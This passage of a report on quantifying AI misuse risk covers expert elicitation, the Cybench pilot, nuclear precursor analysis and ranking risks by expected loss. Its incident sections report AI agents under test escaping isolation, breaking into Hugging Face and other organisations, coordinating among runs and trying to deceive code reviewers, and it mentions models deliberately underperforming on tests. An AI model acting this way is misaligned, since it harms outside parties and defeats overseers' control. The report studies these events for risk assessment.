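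**Eliciting uplift.** Experts receive about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one a model can solve reliably (more than 90% of the time) and estimate the factor for attackers who have that model. Their answers form a curve relating benchmark score to risk, which analysts can use to place a new model without consulting the experts again. Each expert may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one scenario.

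The effect of modest changes in several factors is easy to underestimate, as these invented figures show.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5 percent | 8 percent | 1.6 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 |

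No factor doubles, yet the loss more than triples.

The analysts combine the experts' estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, because a single multiplication would hide their uncertainty. They turn each set of answers into a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a random value for every factor and calculate the loss. A Bayesian network represents which factors depend on which.

Each draw takes all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.2 each and another gives both 0.8. Keeping each expert's answers together yields an average joint probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Mixing the two experts' answers at random would yield 0.25, because it ignores that an expert who expects attackers to succeed at one step tends to expect it at the next.

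For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the loss, the analysts fit a PERT distribution. If a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest, then

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a lower limit of 10, a most likely value of 20 and an upper limit of 150, the mean is 40, twice the most likely value. The upper limit therefore has a large effect on expected loss, although it is usually the estimate the expert is least sure of.

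The simulation accounts for the experts' uncertainty about averages, but not for random variation from year to year. If 5 percent of the draws exceed $1 billion, the experts collectively see a 5 percent chance that the *average* yearly loss exceeds that amount. The chance of a billion-dollar loss next year could be larger or smaller. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses dominate, which is a serious limitation for a developer worried mainly about catastrophes. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

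### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI had piloted the central idea on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group was to develop and install malicious software inside a large company after tricking an employee into letting it in.

The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the solver finds hidden text by breaking into a practice system. Each puzzle comes with the fastest human team's solving time. The pilot used five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts met in a two-hour online workshop, with about 15 minutes per puzzle, and received a baseline of 25 percent from professional forecasters.

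| Model available to the criminals | Estimated probability of success |
|---|---|
| None | 25 percent |
| The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30 to 35 percent |
| A model that solves the hardest Cybench tasks | 40 to 65 percent |

Only nine of the twenty invited experts attended. Two left halfway through, and the organisers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The puzzles also came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt that this led them to raise their estimate each time.

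The organisers had split the experts into two groups, and the last range is wide largely because these groups disagreed. Group A thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B replied that real operations are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. The individual answers for the fourth puzzle show the effect of the discussion.

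| Group | Estimates before discussion | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 55 and 60 percent | 55, 60 and 60 percent |
| B | 32 and 35 percent | 33 and 33 percent |

Within each group the experts' estimates moved closer together, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported a fairly narrow range and seen no sign of the disagreement. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to run at least two separate panels whenever a release decision depends on the estimate.

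The pilot also showed that both groups knew what the puzzles required but disagreed about what solving them implies for real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

### Nine models of cyber attack

The full method has had one large trial so far, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Their indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

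SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each specialist, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the uplift estimates, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

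In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks used. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Murray and colleagues divided each increase among the four factors to find out what drove it. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the invented example above, the probability of success accounts for ln 1.6 / ln 3.6, or 37 percent of the increase, and the number of attackers for 14 percent. In the real models, the largest factor varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The reasons given included a greater risk of arrest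 and a shortage of equipment. Among the tactics, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

Two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, showed a lower loss with current AI than without it. Part of the explanation offered is that unreliable tools can slow down or mislead an attacker. The rest is an artefact of the calculation, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline had. In the PERT example, lowering the upper limit from 150 to 50 reduces the mean from 40 to about 23, although the most likely value is still 20. A developer who saw only the final figure might conclude that AI had made the attack less harmful, even if only the interval had narrowed.

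The estimates also assume that attackers can use everything the model is able to do. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them. For a release decision this has to go back in. If only a share s of the attackers gets such access, and the rest carry on as before, then

expected loss = loss without AI + s × (loss with AI − loss without AI)

With the invented losses of $10 million and $36 million, a share s of 20 percent gives a loss of $15.2 million. Safeguard tests and the fault tree can help estimate s, which also depends on the release condition. The estimates also omit defenders' use of AI, and including it could lower them.

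Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers in decisions, but consider the results suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. This limit is sensible, though the two apparent decreases show that the comparisons need care too.

### Three planted errors

While preparing the baselines, SaferAI tested whether its expert review would catch mistakes. The team gave one reviewer a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their rationales.

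| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50 percent | 85 percent | Too high, perhaps 60 percent |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70 percent | 90 percent | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90 percent | 25 percent | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time favoring a change toward the original. Murray and colleagues take this to show that the process works, at least for cyber attacks.

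Catching all three false values is weak evidence that a reviewer would reliably catch such errors. A reviewer who catches only 37 percent of them would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, so the result does not rule out a poor detection rate. The reviewer also knew that some values might be false, which an ordinary reviewer would not expect. The changes were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points, and an honest mistake might be smaller.

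More fundamentally, the test measured agreement rather than accuracy. The reviewer's views were closer to the team's original figures than to the false ones, but the reviewer and the team could both be wrong in the same way, particularly as they draw on the same public reports. The team had marked the source material for all three steps as weak. A better test would use many reviewers, give some of them no warning, and count how often they object to unaltered figures.

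The experiment supports reviewing each step separately. The original three probabilities multiply to 0.32 and the falsified ones to 0.19. Someone who saw only the product would have noticed a moderate difference at most, because the errors partly cancel.

### Orders of magnitude instead of points

Assessors can also respond to missing data by making less precise estimates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, for the likelihood and severity of new or very rare events. In their framework, assessors trace how each hazard might lead to harm and record their assumptions and evidence, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, the framework has a ten-level risk matrix, with severities from marginal to globally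 catastrophic.

The likelihood estimate uses the three-factor formula for capability, misuse and harm that Touzet and colleagues quote. An assessor might be able to narrow each factor only to a tenfold range.

| Factor | Invented band |
|---|---|
| The capability exists | 0.1 to 1 |
| Someone misuses it | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Harm follows | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Product | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |

The product covers three orders of magnitude because the widths of the bands add up, but the three factors are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their bands. If they are independent, and every position within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90 percent probability of lying between about 5 in a million and 2 in 10,000, which is still a factor of 46.

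Such a range can be enough for a decision. All of it lies below a limit of 1 in 100 and above a limit of 1 in 10 million, so the result is clear if the developer has set either limit for this scenario. A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls inside the range, and the assessor then has to find evidence that narrows one of the factors. A single estimate of 3 in 100,000, near the middle of the range, would have passed that limit without showing that the risk could exceed it.

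Bands have their own defects. Estimates of 9 in 100,000 and 11 in 100,000 are nearly the same but fall in different bands, and an assessor under pressure to approve a release may be tempted to choose the lower one. Bands also hide valuable improvements, because a safeguard that halves a serious risk may leave it in the same band.

The two methods also differ in breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the whole range of hazards coarsely, an approach that Murray and colleagues describe as systematic but potentially overwhelming. SaferAI studies a few scenarios closely and admits that it cannot add them up to a total. A developer could use bands to search widely, then reserve the expensive panels for scenarios whose bands cross a limit.

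Precise figures make a risk model easier to test. If it predicts a tenfold rise in losses and none appears, its builders know they have to revise it. A prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. Numbers also let specialists find the exact step on which they disagree. Reporting a number without its range, or treating the range as if it had been measured, creates false precision. This happens easily. For example, SaferAI told its language model to avoid round numbers, so the last digit of an estimate of 37 percent may come from that instruction.

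### Checking estimates before any catastrophe

The most basic objection to all these methods is that nobody can check the results. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but a panel that puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 1,000 may never find out how good its estimate was. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on also thought that experts struggle to give informed judgments at all without earlier data to calibrate on.

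A developer can still check some of the parts. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. If a panel expects a model to raise novices' success at some task from 20 to 40 percent and the study finds 22 percent, the panel has overestimated the model's effect on that step. Such a study takes months at most, and repeating it would give experts a track record on questions close to those that matter. But these studies test what people can do with a model, and provide little evidence about how many would want to cause harm.

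Researchers can also check risk models against crime data. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can solve the BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks in which it both locks data and threatens to publish it. Security companies should be able to see such a rise, but they would have more trouble proving its cause, because AI models, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time. Jackson and colleagues explain that comparing a risk model with past attacks is also difficult because sources differ widely on how much damage the attacks did. A predicted tenfold increase might be detectable despite these differences, but a rise of 20 percent probably would not be.

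Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the baseline. Estimates of biological risk are often conditional. Righetti, whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. A later uplift study could measure how much AI raises that share, but estimating the resulting change in epidemic risk would still require judgment.

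Once models solve every task in a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one, and the curve from score to risk has no further points. The last risk estimate is then roughly a minimum for any better model. SaferAI chooses benchmarks that are still difficult, but this works only until models catch up, and each new benchmark requires another round of expert elicitation. A developer should therefore have the next benchmark and its estimates ready before it needs them. If it doesn't, treating the model's ability as unknown is safer than extending the curve by guesswork, because the old results don't show how steeply risk rises beyond the last task.

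A test score can also understate a model's ability, if the testers get less out of the model than attackers later will or if the model deliberately performs below its ability. Every estimate based on that score is then too low. Murray and colleagues call this a massive common cause of underestimation, since it would affect all the scenarios at once. Asking more experts would not help, because they would all be basing their estimates on the same wrong score.

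**Experts who share their errors.** Specialists read the same reports and often know each other, so their mistakes are not independent. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. For nine experts with a correlation of 0.5, an invented value, the result is 1.8. Inviting ninety would raise it only to about 2. Recruiting people with different training and information, who are likely to make different mistakes, does more good than enlarging a panel of colleagues.

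SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider intervals, as one might expect of people who know that others disagree with them. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their uncertainty. One expert gave a value for an attack with AI three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Organisers can catch some such slips by asking experts for their reasons. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the group as a whole may be far from the truth.

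### Language models as estimators

A few busy specialists cannot supply thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used a language model for eight of its nine scenarios. The model answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds, such as someone paid to test companies' networks by breaking into them. It analysed what a benchmark task required, gave a range and a best guess, and then criticised its own answer.

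Murray and colleagues compared the language model's estimates with those of the nine human experts on the one scenario both had estimated. The two sets of probabilities differed by 6 percent on average and by at most 15 percent. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the language model's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The gap widened over the whole scenario, where the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If a developer's limit lay between the two results, whether its model passed would depend on which estimator it used.

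It is unclear which was closer to the truth. In earlier tests, the language model's estimates had agreed with those of the more cautious of two human groups, which expected AI to help attackers less and may have been right. But some of its answers were plainly inconsistent. It sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a model that could solve a harder task, even though such a model was supposed to solve all the easier ones too. When the analysts used Cybench and BountyBench results for the same AI models, the estimates of uplift agreed to within 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the estimates are consistent between benchmarks, but doesn't show that they are accurate.

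The five invented experts also vary much less than five people would, because one set of parameters produces all their answers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts under the formula above. A second round of estimates, which usually helps human panels, made no difference.

Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models could also introduce bias. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates, and its own Cybench score helped define the level of current AI. Nothing in the results shows that this biased the estimates, but training could leave a model inclined to play down what such systems can do for criminals. The low estimates for quantities are consistent with this, but equally consistent with the human experts having exaggerated. Only data on outcomes could show which explanation is right, and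 no such data exist for most of these quantities.

Language models may still be worth using because the alternative is often no estimate. They cost little, they can repeat a calculation whenever a benchmark changes, and Murray and colleagues argue that they need only match human forecasters to be useful. They are best suited to finding the factors that most affect the total, so that a developer knows where to focus its human experts. The developer should use a human panel for the estimates on which a release depends, and should compare models from several companies before relying on any of them. If it used a model to estimate the risk of releasing that same model, it would have no independent check on the model or the estimate.

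## Incidents and near misses as evidence

A near miss can fill part of a missing failure record because it shows how far a harmful sequence got before something stopped it. Engineers call such an event a precursor. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's first major report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979.

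### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

American nuclear plants must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They filed 165 reports in 2024 (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine were precursors, and the NRC found a tenth for which the owner had filed no report. The analysts score each event using a fault-tree and event-tree model of the plant where it occurred.

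The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) sets out two calculations. If an event put the plant under strain, such as the loss of its outside power supply, the analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If a safety component was out of order but nothing called on it, they calculate how much this added to the probability of core damage while it lasted:

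increase = (rate with the component broken − normal rate) × time

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 but rises to 3 in 100,000 while one generator is broken. Three months with the generator broken would add 2 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 5 in a million, to the chance of core damage.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if its estimated probability of leading to core damage was at least 1 in a million. If the probability was at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress. The estimate for a 1985 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was 1 in 100. The reactor had lost its normal feedwater, an operator had shut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly, much as at Three Mile Island. This time the operators closed a second valve in the same line and restored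 the feedwater.

### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a storm damaged all six sources of outside power at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. The fuel was not damaged. The NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) estimates how close the plant came to core damage.

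| What happened | How the analysts entered it |
|---|---|
| The storm cut off outside power | Probability of 1 |
| Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water | Certain failure |
| Outside power stayed off for about a day | Certain failure to restore it within 12 hours |
| Operators bypassed the clogged strainer | Success, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure |
| Both generators started and ran | Success, but with their usual chance of failure |

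The analysts take each failure as given but allow for the chance that each success could have been a failure. If they took the successes as given too, every near miss would score zero, because no fuel melted.

The estimated mean probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. About 35 percent of the total came from the most likely route, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

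Without the portable generators and pumps kept at the plant, the estimate would have been about ten times higher. Although the NRC had a detailed model of the plant, it had to rely on judgment for some branches. It had little data on the portable equipment and assumed that it fails three times as often as permanent equipment. If it failed ten times as often, the estimate would rise by 57 percent, and if staff were five times as likely to make errors in using it, the estimate would more than double.

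The figure of 8 in 10,000 is the risk if the storm occurs, not the risk per year. If such a storm hit the plant once every 200 years, an invented frequency, it would add a risk of 4 in a million per year. When the NRC later analysed plants that might have the same vulnerability, it replaced the probability of 1 with the normal frequency of such power losses.

The number of precursors is also a poor measure of risk. Of the 74 that the NRC identified from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, and Duane Arnold was one of them. A few events could likewise account for most of the risk in a register of AI incidents, so a developer needs to know how close each event came to serious harm as well as how many there were.

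### Break-ins during AI tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet and stop them from communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed and how the agents then got past Hugging Face's defences and obtained credentials and some private data.

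Monitoring at OpenAI raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The agents were mainly looking for ways to pass their test, which may have limited the damage. A precursor analyst would not count that focus as a barrier, because agents with a different task might have done more with the same access.

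The NRC's calculation for broken components applies to the weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May, so the isolation was unreliable for much of the next 54 days. A team at OpenAI saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

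A precursor analysis in late May would have set the probability that an agent reaches the internet to 1 and then assessed the remaining barriers. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 0.5 chance that nobody would stop the agents before they attacked an outside system, and a 0.2 chance that the attack would succeed. The probability of a break-in would then be 1 in 10. The NRC's limits do not apply here, because a break-in is far less serious than a core melt, but a probability that high would have been a reason to stop the tests and repair the isolation.

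The exposure is harder to establish. The test had 898 tasks, but this is not the number of runs, because agents can attempt a task many times. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. That proportion, 58 percent, is not a failure rate for agents in general, because the 1,200 had already got around the isolation and they influenced one another.

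At OpenAI's request, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of earlier warning signs therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The test boundary failed because someone had misconfigured the evaluations. To turn the three breaches into a rate, an analyst would need the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system.

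### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. CPO Magazine notes that this case is separate from the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, so it adds new evidence. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the reviewers.

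A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 percent interval for a share p observed in n independent runs:

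[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval is 4.5 to 14.4 percent. AISI's counts also allow a calculation for each of the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9 percent | 11.4 to 35.2 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9 percent | 0.5 to 14.5 percent |
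| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 8.0 percent |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2 percent | 4.5 to 14.4 percent |

The overall figure does not describe any one of these models. It would probably have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs.

All four intervals assume that the runs were independent, but the runs influenced one another. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. In the extreme case, the ten runs count as one episode. Even if such episodes started only once in 1,000 runs, a set of 122 runs would have an 11 percent chance of including at least one. The data are therefore much clearer evidence that the behaviour can spread than of how often it starts.

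The figures also reflect a selection effect, because AISI published them after something had gone wrong in this exercise. Including earlier exercises without an incident would lower the average, although AISI is still checking whether it overlooked similar behaviour in them.

The result does not transfer to released products either. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed that the people and organisations were part of a fictional scenario.

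A developer could try to correct for these differences, but the size of the correction would be a guess. If the rate in ordinary use were 10,000 times lower than in the 122 runs, ten million agent runs would include about 80 with unsanctioned actions; if it were ten million times lower, the expected number would be less than one. The 122 runs provide no evidence for choosing between these corrections.

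The case is valuable because AISI counted by searching all 122 runs with automated tools and having experts analyse them, instead of waiting for complaints. A developer could do the same with a sample of its own runs under the conditions planned for release.

### What incident databases can supply

To turn a count from a public database into a rate, an analyst has to correct it for under-reporting, doubtful attribution to AI and missing exposure:

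rate = reports × share caused by AI / (share reported × exposure)

Suppose AI caused between half and all of the forty incidents reported each year in the opening example, people report between 1 and 20 percent of real events, and the model performed between ten million and a billion runs. The incident rate could then be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 4 in 10,000 runs, a 4,000-fold range. Knowing the number of runs would shrink this to a 40-fold range, so a developer could greatly improve the estimate by publishing that number, even if only to the nearest power of ten.

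Trends in incident reports are also hard to interpret. If journalists and companies look harder for AI incidents after a famous one, the number of reports can rise even though the rate of incidents stays the same.

Many near misses never enter such a database. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption of critical infrastructure. AISI's case might not count under this definition, because it apparently caused no harm. The report also found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

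Nuclear reporting has gaps as well. Owners usually do not have to report the failure of one component if a duplicate is available, and the NRC relies partly on inspections to find such cases. But the NRC knows how many reactors are running and for how long. The database behind its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* covers every precursor since the programme began, and the annual report lists how long each faulty condition lasted, such as 274 days for a failed ventilation control at the Catawba plant.

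Because developers replace models so quickly, only fairly common failures leave a usable record. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, ten million runs would produce about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. A popular model might reach ten million runs within months. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, though, that many runs would most likely produce none. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, and OpenAI has since restricted access to its weights, so its record now describes a model that no customer will use.

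Analysts can pool records from several models if the reports contain enough detail to tell the models apart. The fields that record this detail would help most in converting incident counts into rates.

| Field | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Assigning the event to the right system |
| Access to the internet, tools and accounts | Comparing test conditions with those of a release |
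| All runs searched, including those without an event | Calculating the rate |
| How someone discovered the event | Estimating how many events go unnoticed |
| Start, discovery and containment dates | Measuring how long a barrier was down |
| Steps completed, and barriers that held or failed | Calculating how close the event came to serious harm |
| Contact between runs | Deciding how many independent events there were |
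| Part played by the AI and by people | Separating misuse from unsanctioned action |

The number of runs has to be published regularly, not only after an incident. Otherwise the database would cover only the periods in which something went wrong. Some details, such as an unfixed weakness, would have to stay confidential for a time, but the number of runs would not.

### What the incidents change in a release assessment

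Developers now have some failure data for containment and unauthorised action. Jackson and colleagues count observed incidents among the evidence that can update a Bayesian network, and AISI's figures can illustrate such an update. Suppose a developer had expected unsanctioned action in 1 of 1,000 runs under AISI's conditions, and gave this belief the weight of 1,000 earlier runs. Adding AISI's 122 runs, and counting the ten with unsanctioned action as independent, raises the estimate to 11 in 1,122, or about 1 percent. Counting the ten as one episode raises the estimated rate of new episodes only to 2 in 1,122, or about 0.2 percent.

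Even the higher result is far below the 8.2 percent that AISI observed, because the old belief still outweighs the new data. A developer in this position should check whether that belief was based on weaker models and, if so, give it less weight. AISI made a similar mistake when it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew.

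The incidents are most directly relevant to internal use, which is often the first stage of a release. They are a reason to treat isolation as a barrier that can fail for weeks, and to estimate separately how long a failure would go unnoticed. They also affect the estimate for theft of the weights, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is evidence that an intruder could get far inside a developer's systems. OpenAI and AISI have since tightened their controls, so the next estimate has to account for these changes, though nobody has yet measured their effect over a long period.

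In these events, agents took some early steps in a possible sequence leading to loss of control, such as leaving isolation and coordinating without permission. A later barrier is people's ability to stop the agents. It held when OpenAI and AISI used it, but two successes are very little evidence that it is reliable.

The incidents provide much less evidence about catastrophic misuse. No criminal asked for help in these tests, and the safeguards a criminal would face were reduced or switched off. The human reviewer in AISI's case stopped an attack and Hugging Face's defences did not, but neither outcome shows how well a laboratory supplier or a hospital would resist an attacker who uses AI. The later branches of the event tree therefore still depend on expert judgment.

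## Ranking risks and release options by expected loss

Tests, expert panels and incident records give a developer separate estimates of very different harms, such as bank fraud and an attack on a power grid. To decide which to deal with first, the developer needs a common scale. Expected loss provides one. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its loss, summed over the outcomes:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

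Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as likelihood multiplied by damage, but their own list of scenarios, likelihoods and damages does not by itself show which of two risks is greater.

### Two invented risks

Suppose that in the first year of general access, criminals might use the model to defraud a bank's customers (risk A), or attackers might use it to shut down a country's power grid for weeks (risk B).

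| Risk | Probability in the year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 million | $10 million |
| B | 1 in 10,000 (median estimate) | $500 billion | $50 million |

B comes first by a factor of five. The figure for A could come from crime records, while the one for B has to come from an expert panel. Let the panel's 90 percent interval run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, with the skewed log-normal shape that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. The order reverses if B's true probability is below 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the median, because its expected loss is then less than $10 million. With σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40, the chance of this is

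P(order reverses) = Φ(−ln 5 / 1.40) ≈ 0.12

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

The $50 million is also too low because it uses the median probability, and expected loss requires the mean. Using the formula from the reactor example, median × exp(σ²/2), B's expected loss is about $133 million. About 40 percent of that comes from the 5 percent chance that B's probability exceeds 1 in 1,000, the range the panel knows least about.

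| 90 percent interval around B's median | Chance that A is the larger risk | Mean expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold either way | 1 percent | $62 million |
| Tenfold | 12 percent | $133 million |
| Thirtyfold | 22 percent | $420 million |
| Hundredfold | 28 percent | $2.5 billion |

A wider interval makes the ranking less certain and raises B's expected loss, so an expert who widens it out of modesty makes B look far worse. In the last row, nearly a third of the mean comes from probabilities above 1, which the log-normal curve allows but which are impossible. Capping them at 1 lowers the mean to about $2 billion. A developer who ranks by the mean should also report the median and the chance that the ranking is reversed.

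### When the order survives poor data

If only one of the two risks is uncertain, the chance of a reversal falls to 5 percent when the gap between the medians equals the factor in the 90 percent interval. A tenfold interval thus calls for a tenfold gap, and the fivefold gap between A and B falls short. If both are uncertain and their errors are independent, the required gap is

exp(√[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²])

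where k₁ and k₂ are the factors in the two intervals. Two tenfold intervals require a 26-fold gap. A twofold interval for A would hardly matter, since it raises the chance of a reversal by only about one percentage point.

In the event-tree example, errors shared by the estimates for the two release conditions largely cancelled out in the comparison. Errors will mostly not cancel in a comparison of bank fraud with a grid attack, because those estimates have few inputs in common.

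A developer with a limited budget should rank measures by the loss they prevent, because the larger risk is not always the better place to spend money. Suppose a million dollars could either halve A or reduce B by 2 percent. Halving A would prevent $5 million of expected loss, while the measure against B would prevent only $2.7 million, even using the mean estimate for B.

### Scores in place of numbers

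Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The following five-point scales are invented but typical.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below $1 million |
| 2 | From 1 in 1,000 | From $1 million |
| 3 | From 1 in 100 | From $10 million |
| 4 | From 1 in 10 | From $100 million |
| 5 | From 1 in 2 | From $1 billion |

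If the organisation multiplies the scores, A gets 4 × 4 = 16 and B gets 1 × 5 = 5. The matrix ranks A far above B, although B's expected loss is at least five times as high. One reason is that losses of $1 billion and $500 billion both fall in the top band.

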